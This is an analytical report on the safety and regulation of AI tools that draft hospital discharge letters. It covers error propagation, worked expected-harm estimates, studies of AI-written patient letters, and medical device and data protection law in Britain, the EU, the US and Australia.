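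### Which reasons have survived

Weak performance was a fair reason to keep language models away from diagnosis in 2023 and much of 2024. Scott and colleagues ranked decision support low for technical maturity, but they relied on literature from before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, so their ranking describes models that hospitals no longer need to buy. Models now diagnose difficult cases better than a generalist working alone when they have the relevant facts in writing. A hospital that still justifies starting with discharge letters by saying that AI is bad at medicine is relying on old evidence.

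Three narrower reasons remain. Nobody has shown that patients in ordinary hospitals do better when their doctors have AI advice, the model often does not receive the facts, and clinicians do not reliably act on good advice. These reasons justify trials and caution, but only the last two are strongly specific to advice, and drafted letters also have a version of the missing-facts problem. Letters still have the advantage that doctors can check them against a fixed source and already sign them.

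AI Consult also makes the distinction behind the ranking less clear. In Nairobi, the model checks what the clinician has entered, whereas a drafting tool writes first and leaves a tired doctor to find its mistakes. If AI Consult misses a mistake, the patient gets the care they would have had anyway. A false alarm mostly wastes time, unless the clinician acts on it. A hospital could use the same order for discharge letters, with the doctor writing the plan and the model then searching the record for anything the plan leaves out, such as the shadow on the X-ray.

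## What happens when an error gets through

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening despite not having diabetes (Nolan, 2025, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*). His GP practice used an AI tool to summarise incoming documents. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary said he had type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, listed medicines with doses, and named the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to the NHS, a staff member spotted the mistake and began to correct it, then got distracted and saved the original version. That entry presumably led to the invitation. The day after the invitation arrived, a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test, and the two of them found it in his record.

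An error in a hospital's discharge letter reaches a patient along the same chain. The model makes a mistake in the draft, the signing doctor misses it, the next doctor or the patient acts on it, and harm follows. Multiplying the four probabilities and weighting the result by how bad the harm is gives the expected harm of one letter:

expected harm = P(error) × P(missed) × P(acted on) × P(harm) × severity

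Each probability applies only to errors that got past the previous step. When the error is an omission, acting on it means treating the patient without the missing fact. Because the probabilities multiply, a use is safe if any one step stops nearly every error. The argument for starting with letters depends on doctors catching nearly every error before they sign.

### A letter and a drug dose compared

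The table compares what happens to 1,000 discharge letters and 1,000 recommendations from a tool that suggests drug doses on the ward. Nearly all the numbers are assumptions. Each tool makes 50 dangerous errors, so the comparison depends on what happens after an error.

| Per 1,000 uses | Discharge letter | Dose recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Model makes a dangerous error | 50 (assumed) | 50 (assumed) |
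| Signing doctor or prescriber misses it | 25 (half, assumed) | 15 (30%, assumed) |
| Next person acts on it | 20 (80%, assumed) | 7.5 (half, assumed) |
| Patient comes to harm | 3.2 (16%, from GP records) | 1.5 (20%, assumed) |
| Severity, if a short readmission counts as 1 | 1 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) |
| Expected harm | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The 16% comes from *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults* (Klepacz, Long and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the records of 263 people aged 65 or over at seven English general practices. Hospital doctors had requested 551 actions, such as a new prescription or a blood test, in 160 letters. The practices left 50 of these undone without recording a reason, and eight of the 50 led to harm. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 8% and 29%. A request missing from a letter would probably do about as much harm as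 one that a GP receives but doesn't carry out. It may do more, because GPs probably decided that some of the requests they received didn't matter and skipped them without recording why.

On these numbers, the two uses are almost equal. People stop about 42 of the 50 dose errors, because a prescriber on the ward has the patient and the drug chart at hand, and a pharmacist or nurse usually sees the order before the patient takes the drug. They stop only 30 of the 50 letter errors, because the signing doctor may be checking from memory and the GP has little to compare the letter with.

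For letters, the last step reduces the expected harm most. Of the 20 errors people act on, about 17 cause no harm because the missed test would have been normal or the patient managed without the tablets. A hospital can't control that, but it can influence how often the tool makes mistakes and how often the signing doctor finds them. If doctors missed 90% of the dangerous errors instead of half, the expected harm would rise from 3.2 to 5.8. If they missed only 20%, it would fall to 1.3.

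A hospital writes one letter per stay but may adjust doses many times, and three recommendations in a stay would break the near tie by raising the dose tool's figure to 9.0. Severity matters just as much. If one dose harm in 20 were fatal, and a death counted as much as 100 short readmissions, the dose tool would reach about 10 with a single recommendation. Letters may well be the less harmful use, but that is because hospitals write fewer of them and the worst cases are probably rarer, and the doctor's signature contributes less than is usually argued.

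### What poor letters already do to patients

Problems with discharge letters were harming patients before hospitals let AI draft them. *Workforce and patient safety*, a 2025 report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety failures in English healthcare, describes several cases. In one, a hospital changed a patient's insulin and nobody wrote a letter. A community nurse who didn't know about the change gave the patient insulin, and the patient became unresponsive and had to go back to hospital.

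In another case, a doctor drafted the letter before the patient's bile-duct procedure and clicked "completed" instead of "save". Nobody updated the letter before the patient went home, so it did not mention the procedure. The patient saw a GP about continuing pain and later died of pancreatitis, a known complication of such procedures. A tool that drafts letters overnight could leave a letter out of date in the same way.

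The wider figures are harder to attribute to discharge letters. *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital* cites a review in which nearly half of adult and elderly patients had a medication error or an unintended discrepancy after leaving hospital, and nearly 20% had an adverse drug event. These numbers cover everything that went wrong with the medicines, including mistakes by patients and pharmacies. Schwarz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, reviewed 29 studies of the risks of discharge letters. Twelve dealt with delay and twelve with missing information. One of them, an Australian study of 16,496 admissions, linked the timing of letters to readmission. Sicker patients may again account for part of that link.

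Better drafting can prevent only some of the harm, because practices can also mishandle letters after they arrive. *Processing of discharge summaries in general practice* (2018), an earlier study by the same group as Klepacz and colleagues, looked at patients aged 75 or over after emergency admissions. Practices failed to carry out at least one request in 46% of the letters that contained any, and harm followed in 8%. By 2022–23 the failure rate for this age group had fallen to 21.5%. Common reasons for the remaining failures included unclear requests and missing information, which a good draft could fix. Other reasons arose in the practice, such as a decision that nobody wrote down.

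### The case that letter errors do less damage

The best argument for starting with letters is that there is usually more time to catch an error. A wrong dose on a ward can injure a patient within the hour. Most patients who go home are stable, so a mistake in the letter usually takes days or weeks to matter, and somebody may notice it in that time, as the nurse in London did.

Several people handle the letter, but fewer may read it than proponents suggest. The Professional Record Standards Body told HSSIB that administrators now commonly process letters and that a GP may never see them. Some GPs who do see them told the investigators that they don't read the whole letter and only want to know what the hospital needs from them. A mistake in the requested actions will therefore be read, though not necessarily by anyone who could recognise it, and a mistake in the middle of the narrative may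 not be read at all.

Doctors' own letters often contain errors, so the fairest comparison is between harm with the tool and harm without it. *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors* cites Australian, American and Canadian studies that found medication errors in roughly 10% to 40% of discharge documents. Suppose, as a further assumption in the worked example, that doctors writing alone send out 40 dangerous errors per 1,000 letters. The 25 that remain after review of the AI drafts would then be an improvement, and expected harm would fall from 5.1 to 3.2, even though the reviewers miss half of the model's errors.

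Whether real drafts pass this test depends on the hospital. The London drafts carried less potential for harm than the doctors' letters, while those in San Francisco carried slightly more. A newer study covers long stays, which most earlier comparisons had left out. Spangler (2026) reports in *Study* that researchers at Stony Brook University in New York State had doctors compare summaries by GPT-5.2 with human ones for 60 cases. The doctors preferred the AI version 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in it. Its estimated potential for harm was not significantly different, but a sample of 60 cases could have revealed only a large difference.

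Britain's Royal College of GPs wants an independent evaluation showing that an AI tool for drafting discharge summaries is at least as safe as current practice, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The College wants the tool tested in busy hospitals and the evaluation published in full. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used the tool since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally. The same standard ought to apply to clinical tools. A dose recommender should be compared with doctors, who sometimes prescribe the wrong dose, because judging letters against human error and dose tools against perfection decides in advance that letters are safer.

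### How a letter error spreads

Errors in discharge letters are worse than a single wrong decision on a ward, partly because the next doctor usually can't check the letter. HSSIB's investigators never found inpatient notes or medication charts in the shared records that let English care providers see each other's information. A GP who doubts a statement in the letter has to ring the ward, ask the patient or let it go.

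Sending a corrected version may not help either. In one HSSIB case, a hospital sent a community service a referral and a letter that did not mention insulin, followed by two more referrals that asked for it. Staff processed only the first referral, and the patient went back to hospital with a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Practices receive so many duplicates that they often assume a second copy is another duplicate.

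An error may also stay in a patient's record unless the patient catches it, according to Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports this warning and cases that Healthwatch collected. In one, a test had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, but an AI scribe left out "null" and the patient was left with an alarming diagnosis. In another, a scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British GPs, 45 of the 141 who used scribes said they saw errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant to critical implications.

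Copying matters more when language models both read and write the records. Suppose the false Prozac entry reaches a GP's file and the patient later goes into hospital. Staff copy the medicine into the admission note. The hospital's drafting tool can then quote the note word for word and link to it, so the statement will pass a check for invented text. The signing doctor sees a statement with a source, and by then only the patient is likely to object.

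A flaw in a template or prompt is also worrying because it affects the same part of every letter, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's letters. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) gives examples of widespread harm from faults in ordinary health software. A failure in the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women, and coding errors in QRisk2, a heart disease risk calculator, affected 270,000 people.

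The numbers could be similar for letters. English acute hospitals discharged 301,412 patients in January 2025. If one in ten left with a test result still pending, every hospital used the same drafting tool, and an update made the tool drop pending results, about 30,000 letters would omit them in a month. The formula for expected harm does not capture this, because it gives the same average whether the errors are scattered or all of one kind.

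A single correction fixes a repeated fault everywhere, but somebody has to notice the fault first. One unit in HSSIB's report failed to send several discharge letters over about a year, and the hospital found out only when a GP got in touch.

### Which parts of the letter carry the risk

The parts of a discharge letter differ a good deal in how an error could harm a patient and who could notice it, but ranking letters as a low-risk use treats the whole letter as one task.

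| Part | A dangerous error | Who might notice | Safest way to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Procedure missing | Patient, if asked | Model drafts, doctor edits |
| Medication list | Stopped drug still listed | Pharmacist or patient | Software copies it, doctor explains changes |
| Pending tests | Outstanding result not mentioned | Almost nobody | Software copies it from the laboratory system |
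| Follow-up plan | Repeat scan missing, or appointment invented | Patient, if a doctor explained the plan | Doctor writes it, model looks for gaps |

A GP can treat a patient safely without most of the narrative, such as the day the fever went down. The exceptions are facts that change how the GP interprets a new symptom, as knowing about the bile-duct procedure would have done.

Medicines accounted for 30 of the 50 undone requests that Klepacz and colleagues found and for five of the eight harms. Usually the practice had not added a new regular medicine to the patient's list. Failing to remove a drug can be just as harmful. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge*, a report by HSSIB's predecessor, HSIB, centres on Ann Midson, who inadvertently received two blood-thinning drugs at once after medicines information was not passed properly between hospital,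 GP and pharmacy.

Klepacz and colleagues found fewer requests for tests and investigations than for medication, but practices were more likely to leave them undone. Practices did not carry out ten of the 58 test requests (17%), compared with 8% of the medication requests, and three of those ten omissions led to harm. The GPs had received these requests. When a letter does not mention a test result that is still outstanding, as with the 78-year-old woman's blood test, the GP has no reason to look for it.

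The model's choices come closest to medical decisions in the follow-up plan. Doctors often write these plans badly themselves. *Hospital discharge documentation of a designated clinician for follow-up care* examined 1,130 letters for American stroke and hip fracture patients, and 198 of them named no clinician or clinic responsible for follow-up. A plan can also fail after the letter arrives. HSSIB reports that staff handling one letter accidentally marked a request for cancer follow-up as needing no further action. The woman's repeat X-ray is this kind of request, and a draft that leaves out the reason for the X-ray makes that mistake easier.

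### Letters written for patients

Some hospitals want to use language models to rewrite the doctor's letter in plain language for the patient. A clinician can check this version before it goes out, but no clinician reads it afterwards. The patient takes the tablets as the page describes, so a GP or pharmacist has little chance to catch an error first.

In *The quality and safety of using generative AI* (2024), Stanceski, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write patient instructions from 100 discharge letters from a Boston hospital. Doctors and pharmacists compared the instructions with the letters and found potentially harmful problems caused by the model in 18 of the 100, including hallucinations in six. One set of instructions doubled a dose of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, from one 400 mg tablet twice a day to two tablets twice a day. Only half included every follow-up action, and 42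 added actions that were not in the original letter. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study came out, so 18% is not a reliable error rate for a current model, but the kinds of error are still worth testing for.

Later work has focused on whether patients understand the letters. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (2026), gave 48 trained patient actors in Germany an ordinary discharge letter and a GPT-4 version written for patients, in random order. The actors then explained the important points in their own words. They missed 24.3% of the points with the patient version and 34.8% with the ordinary letter. The gain was largest for medicines, where the share of points they explained fully rose from 50.8% to 66.9%.

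The comparison slightly favors the model. GPT-4 dropped five of the 72 safety points when it rewrote the letters, and the researchers excluded those five from the scores of both versions. If they had counted the five as missed by readers of the patient version, the share of missed points would have been about 30%, still lower than for the ordinary letter.

*Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (Cheng, 2026) describes similar results by Kumar and colleagues, particularly for people who find health information hard to follow. In the children's emergency department trial, AI-drafted papers did not improve families' understanding of the visit. All three studies tested understanding, but patients can understand a letter that gives the wrong dose.

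Clear letters may still make the whole system safer. GPs told HSSIB that the patient's copy is an important backup when the hospital's letter does not arrive, and patients found many of the errors that Healthwatch collected. A woman who knows from her own letter that she needs another X-ray in six weeks can ask for it even if the GP's version leaves it out. But a clinician has to check her version against the record, or at least against a signed letter, because her letter and the GP's may otherwise contain the same mistake.

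### HSSIB's investigation of AI scribes

HSSIB announced an investigation into ambient AI scribes in hospitals on 6 August 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026). HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the investigators will ask how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, what the safety risks are, and who locally and nationally considers themselves accountable. They are concentrating on acute care for adults and expect to publish their findings in summer 2027.

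The investigation covers tools that listen to conversations, so software that drafts a letter from the existing record falls outside it. Much of what it finds should still apply, because scribes also produce letters and summaries for a clinician to sign. HSSIB said it started the investigation because hospitals are adopting scribes faster than anyone is establishing their safety, and because it sees signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to reveal new risks reliably. Both concerns are also relevant to letter-drafting software. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that few letters contain a harmful mistake, particularly when a GP who receives one can't tell that a model wrote it.

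## Medical device law, patient data and liability

HSSIB's worry that AI incidents go unreported has a legal side. A company that makes a medical device must keep looking for harm after the sale and report serious incidents to the regulator. A company whose software only drafts discharge letters has no such duty in Britain, because the MHRA does not count that software as a medical device. Advocates of starting with letters cite this lighter regulation as one of their reasons. It helps tools reach hospitals faster, but doctors and hospitals have to make checks that device law would have required of the maker. Other countries have different rules on which software counts as a medical device.

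### What makes software a device, and what that costs

In British law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising show the intended purpose. The same thermometer is a medical device if it is sold for checking a child's fever, but not if it is sold for roasting meat.

Regulators sort devices into classes by risk. According to MedDeviceGuide, a website for device makers, the maker of a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, declares that the product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation must examine and certify the product before it goes on sale. Britain calls these organisations approved bodies, and the EU calls them notified bodies. According to the Swedish Government, there were very few notified bodies when the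 EU's current device rules took effect in 2021.

After launch, makers still have to keep a risk file, monitor the product in use and control changes to it. Controlling changes is awkward for language models because suppliers regularly retire old versions. In the MHRA collection of test reports, NHS England describes replacing one version of Anthropic's Claude with a newer one in Safe Summarisation, its prototype summariser. The checks included a written comparison of the two models, a rerun on two weeks of notes, a statistical test of the quality scores and a short clinical review. The maker of a device in a higher class may also have to notify the approved body of a change like this or go through a further assessment.

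Class I status costs much less but provides less assurance. TORTUS, whose AI scribe is a self-certified Class I device, points out in the same collection that no approved body oversees how makers monitor such devices.

### Britain's guidance of July 2026

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published by the MHRA on 29 July 2026, sets out where Britain currently draws the line between medical devices and other software. It covers software that turns speech into text and other documents, and gives nine examples.

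| Example | What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | No |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | No |
| 3 | Sorts patient information into lists for a clinician to confirm, with reminders about missing data | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge letter for a clinician to review and edit | No |
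| 6 | Summarises a consultation and offers "insights" with diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| 7 | Works exactly like Example 2, but the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| 8 | Saves its notes without review, then chooses and orders tests | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses from test results | Yes |

Example 5 closely fits a tool like Imperial's. The software in the example may use the patient's electronic record as well as conversations. Imperial's tool works from notes alone, so it isn't strictly a voice product, but the MHRA's reasoning depends on what the software does with existing information and should apply here too.

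The exemption applies only if the maker does not intend the product to "derive or recommend any new information" that would affect a clinician's decisions. This limits how useful a letter can be. A tool that copies the two creatinine readings from the notes of the 78-year-old woman with pneumonia stays outside device law. If its maker designed it to diagnose an acute kidney injury that no doctor had recorded, it would come close to Example 9, although the GP would probably find the diagnosis more helpful than the readings.

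Tools that check a doctor's own text are in a similar position. If the doctor writes the plan and the software points out that the notes mention a repeat X-ray, this looks like the reminders in Example 3. If the software suggested a CT scan instead, it would be proposing its own follow-up, as in Example 6.

Advertising can make software a medical device even if the software itself doesn't change. In Example 7, the maker claims that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", and that claim is enough to make it a device. Makers of letter-drafting software therefore have a reason to advertise time savings and avoid claims about patients' health. They may also have less reason to pay for trials that would show whether better letters prevent harm.

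A disclaimer does not by itself keep a product from being treated as a medical device. The maker in Example 6 warns users that the insights do not replace ordinary diagnosis, but the MHRA still treats the product as a device because the maker designed the feature and its sales staff discuss it. The MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way of reducing risk and expects makers to design the risk out first.

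The MHRA accepts that an unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose, so an AI scribe that occasionally hallucinates a diagnosis does not become a medical device. It still expects makers to reduce the risk of hallucinations, but the law firm Bristows points out in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* that the MHRA has no power over software that is not a medical device. Bristows suggests two ways the expectation could still matter. The MHRA might treat a failure to limit the software as an implied medical claim, or the maker might breach DCB0129, the NHS safety standard for suppliers of health software, and lose the right to sell to the NHS.

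Products that count as devices then need a class. Britain still uses rules from a 1993 EU directive, under which most software is Class I. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is Class IIa, and the MHRA reads this phrase broadly to include giving a doctor decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, and claiming to support a clinician's diagnostic work. A diagnostic assistant like the one tested in Nairobi would probably be Class IIa in Britain, while a letter-drafting tool would have no class.

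### NHS England's change of course

The position on letters was different in 2025, when NHS England's guidance on AI scribes treated summarising with generative AI as enough to make a product a medical device, at least in Class I. When NHS England announced in October 2025 that it wanted to set up a national registry of scribe suppliers, it required them to hold Class I status, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS advice site. Bristows considers NHS England's reading of the law contentious and says the uncertainty held up adoption. NHS England has since removed the passage on summarising from its guidance.

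NHS England did so while developing its own summarising tools. In the test report on Safe Summarisation, which the MHRA also published in July 2026, NHS England writes that it "currently intends" to certify the tool itself as Class I. A second NHS England tool, which drafts parts of discharge letters at two London trusts, already has Class I status. According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, NHS England presented this second tool in April 2026 as the first AI medical device for which it is the manufacturer.

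The new guidance appears to make Class I status unnecessary for a tool that only drafts letters, but NHS England does not seem to have withdrawn its Class I plan for Safe Summarisation. One reason to keep the plan is that the test report describes the prototype as "decision support", and the prototype's intended users include clinicians preparing for meetings where specialists decide on treatment. A manufacturer that makes such claims cannot easily rely on Example 5. Another reason is that voluntary Class I status would give the NHS a formal duty to monitor a tool it hopes to use in many hospitals.

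NHS England and the MHRA describe discharge letters somewhat inconsistently in their joint documents. Both signed a letter to hospitals, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), which went out on the same day as the guidance. The letter confirms that drafting correspondence for review is outside device law. It also predicts that voice tools will come to support "more advanced actions", such as creating discharge summaries and ordering medicines or tests. The guidance, however, puts discharge summaries outside device law and ordering within it.

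### The United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists five: administrative support for a healthcare facility, healthy-lifestyle software, electronic patient records, software that moves or displays data, and some clinical decision support.

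A tool that drafts letters sounds administrative, but the Act illustrates that exclusion with jobs such as billing and appointment schedules. The FDA deals with discharge papers under decision support, the same heading as software that recommends treatments. Decision support escapes device law only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or a sensor.
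2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in guidance issued on 6 January 2026, which replaced a 2022 version. It reissued the guidance on 29 January with a small correction. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law.

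Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the reissued text, lists "Patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that can stay outside device law. One example is software that uses the patient's record to recommend assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment. Another is software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional prepare the discharge papers.

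Neither example involves a language model that reads six days of notes and writes the hospital course. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, nevertheless takes the passage to mean that generating such summaries is not a device function. This reading is reasonable, since both examples go further than a plain summary by proposing care. But the FDA's text is non-binding and does not discuss invented or missing content in a generated summary.

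The closest example to a model's summary is software that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a specific diagnosis, which a professional must review and finalise. The FDA leaves this software within the device definition but says it does not intend to enforce the rules against it. If the software also analysed the image, the FDA would enforce them.

A badly designed letter tool could still fail the fourth criterion and be regulated as a device. The FDA recommends that software identify the information it uses and tell the professional when expected data are missing. One of its examples of a regulated device suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not disclose which parts of the patient's record it considered. A discharge tool that proposed follow-up without disclosing which notes it had read would have the same fault.

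Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a doctor signs a letter without the repeat X-ray because the draft did not mention it. The FDA is most concerned about automation bias in urgent decisions, where professionals have no time to check. A letter is less urgent, but the doctors in earlier studies often did not check even when they had time.

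Much diagnostic advice from software also faces little device regulation in the United States. Software can give a doctor a ranked list of tests to consider, or of treatments for a known condition, without being regulated as a device. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that lists possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. It does regulate software that reads scans, raises an alarm for sepsis, or predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours. An American hospital that used a language model for a second opinion on a puzzling, non-urgent case might therefore face little more device regulation than one that used it to write discharge letters.

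The FDA is stricter about software that advises patients directly. It treats this software as a medical device, though it does not enforce its device rules for some low-risk products. A plain-language letter that a doctor has approved is probably still the doctor's advice. That would be harder to argue for a chatbot that answers the patient's questions about the letter at home.

### The European Union and Australia

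The EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but its classification rules are stricter. Under Rule 11, software that provides information used to make diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa. The European Commission's software guidance, MDCG 2019-11 (revised in 2025), applies this to nearly all software with a medical purpose, so very little can remain in Class I.

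Sweden's Medical Products Agency applied the rule in early 2026 to an AI scribe made by the Swedish company Tandem Health, which describes the outcome in *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026). Inspectors examined the scribe's technical file and advertising, and tested it on simulated consultations. They concluded in a preliminary report that it belonged in at least Class IIa, while Tandem had put it in Class I, because other clinicians would later use its notes to make decisions and because it organised and interpreted what people said as well as transcribing it. Tandem's own risk file also listed delayed diagnosis among the dangers.

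Tandem obtained Class IIa certification in May 2026, so it now benefits if its competitors need the same, and it admits that it is not neutral. The finding also has limits as a precedent, because Tandem had already declared its scribe a device, and a maker that claims no medical purpose could argue that Rule 11 does not apply. But the Swedish reasoning would apply even more strongly to a discharge letter than to a consultation note, since hospitals write discharge letters so that another doctor can act on them.

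Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, argues that summarising tools can be devices because they shape the information on which a doctor bases a diagnosis, but acknowledges that earlier writers tended to disagree. Bristows reports that the EU has no definitive guidance on scribes, although Norway's regulator has reportedly referred the question to the committee that handles borderline products. For now, a hospital in Groningen may use its vendor's drafting tool under one interpretation of the rules while a hospital in Stockholm expects a certificate. Northern Ireland also follows the EU regulation, so the same letter tool could need certification in Belfast but not in Liverpool.

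Device status in the EU also affects duties under the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body count as high-risk under the Act. Their makers then have further duties, such as on data quality, though they can build these into their existing quality system. Blatti notes that other healthcare software is high-risk only if its use appears on a separate list in the Act. A letter tool outside device law would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules too.

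The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Is your ambient scribe high-risk under the EU AI Act?* (Braidwood, 2026) describes a proposed package, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. A Class IIa scribe therefore has until at least August 2027 to comply. The overlap between the Act and medical device law remains unpopular with industry, and RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports calls at a Barcelona conference for a simpler framework.

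Australia's formal position is close to Britain's. Its regulator, the TGA, exempts documentation tools, as Scott and colleagues noted, and the law firm Barry Nilsson considers scribes that only transcribe or translate unlikely to be medical devices. The TGA requires other scribes to be registered unless another exemption applies.

Few products seem to stay within that limit. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that the TGA examined 12 scribes and found device functions in eight. None of the suppliers had registered, and the makers had relied on standard disclaimers. According to RACGP, the Australian college of GPs, developers had argued that their products were not devices because they were meant to summarise notes. The TGA's review shows that a product can quickly stop qualifying for the exemption as its maker adds features.

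### "Inference machines"

Britain's Royal College of Physicians objects to the July guidance because it thinks summarising is a clinical judgement. The College argues that AI scribes and drafting tools select which facts are important enough to include, so they work as "inference machines" and can influence a doctor's decisions. It finds it hard to see how the software differs from decision support when a summary informs treatment.

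For example, leaving the shadow on the woman's X-ray out of the discharge letter has the same effect as a doctor deciding that it doesn't matter, although nobody intended the software to make that decision.

The MHRA holds that software's purpose, not its technology, determines whether it is a medical device. Its guidance compares a scribe with software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The summary may be very useful to doctors, but recording what experts said is still documentation. There is a good practical argument for this, since almost any summary involves choosing what to include. If that choice were enough to make software a medical device, a general-purpose program that shortened a long email between two surgeons could become one.

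The British and Swedish regulators disagree about who relies on the text. The MHRA focuses on the clinician who reviews the draft and can correct it, while Sweden's regulator focuses on the clinicians who later read the finished note and act on it. The Swedish view is more accurate for discharge letters, because the signing doctor may never see the patient again, and the GP, who often can't see the hospital's notes, will decide what to do next. The British view depends on the reviewer catching errors, and many got past review in the children's emergency department trial.

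The College is also right that the guidance lets two identical products have different legal status, as in Examples 2 and 7. Regulating by purpose always has this effect. The alternative, regulating by capability, would be difficult with language models, because a model that can summarise a note can usually suggest a diagnosis if asked, so nearly every product built on one would qualify as a medical device.

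Still, the loss of Class I status may matter less than the College implies. No outside body checks a Class I device before sale, and registration would not have required evidence that a tool picks out the shadow on an X-ray. The main loss is the maker's duty to monitor its product and report serious incidents, which a regulator could impose without certifying every letter tool. The College asks for continued oversight and systems to detect harm, and warns that a serious failure now could lead to much heavier restrictions later.

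But the College also wants scribes that connect fully to the patient's record and can help doctors order the right tests, and it fears that makers will avoid such features to stay outside device law. The law may keep some useful functions out of letter tools. But software that orders tests can do more damage than software that drafts a paragraph, so it is reasonable to require a certificate for it.

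### Patient data

Data protection law applies to a letter tool whether or not it is a medical device. In the EU and Britain, health information has special protection, but a hospital may use it without consent when the purpose is to provide care. The hospital remains responsible for the data. A company that runs the model for the hospital acts on its instructions, under a contract that limits what the company may do. If the company wants to keep the letters to improve its own product, it needs a separate legal basis for that purpose.

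In the United States, the privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) govern how hospitals use patient records. A vendor that handles these records for a hospital signs a business associate agreement, which sets out what it may use them for. Hospitals can use records for treatment and ordinary operations without special permission from the patient, but research usually requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

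Hospitals therefore rely heavily on contracts with their suppliers. Groningen's arrangement keeps its suppliers' staff away from the data, while hospitals that run models on their own machines, such as the one in Brussels, avoid most of the problem. NHS England and the MHRA advise hospitals to secure the right to audit a supplier and to manage changes when the underlying model is updated. Hospitals may still struggle to check a supplier's promises before signing. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on scribes sold to British clinicians, describes a lack of support for checking what makers claim about device status and data protection.

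Testing a tool on patient data has a different legal basis from using the data for care. British doctors may share a patient's information without asking when this serves the patient's own care, known as direct care, because patients expect it. Running a new model over last year's records is not direct care, because it does not benefit the patients in them.

Before language models were in use, the Royal Free hospital in London gave Google's DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients while the two were testing an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. Although the app was meant to help patients, Britain's National Data Guardian advised that the records had been shared for testing and not for direct care. In 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the hospital had broken data protection law.

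A letter tool can be part of patient care at one stage and research or evaluation at another. When a doctor uses a draft to write up today's patient, the processing is part of that patient's care. When researchers compare drafts with old letters, as in San Francisco and London, it is research or evaluation and needs its own approval or properly anonymised records. A silent trial, in which the tool writes drafts for current patients that no doctor sees, is still testing, although it resembles care. NHS England avoided the question with Safe Summarisation by using synthetic notes, but this meant it did not learn how the tool handles messy real notes.

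If the tool is a medical device, Mills & Reeve explains that a hospital may use it without a UKCA mark (which shows that it meets British rules) in limited circumstances, such as a clinical investigation. The MHRA must be told about the investigation. A letter tool outside device law needs no such notice, so a first trial is easier to start, but the regulator may never hear of it.

Letter tools have one clear privacy advantage over AI scribes, because they read existing notes and don't record anyone. This gives patients no ground for a claim like the class action filed in November 2025 against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, whose patients allege that its AI scribe recorded consultations without proper consent.

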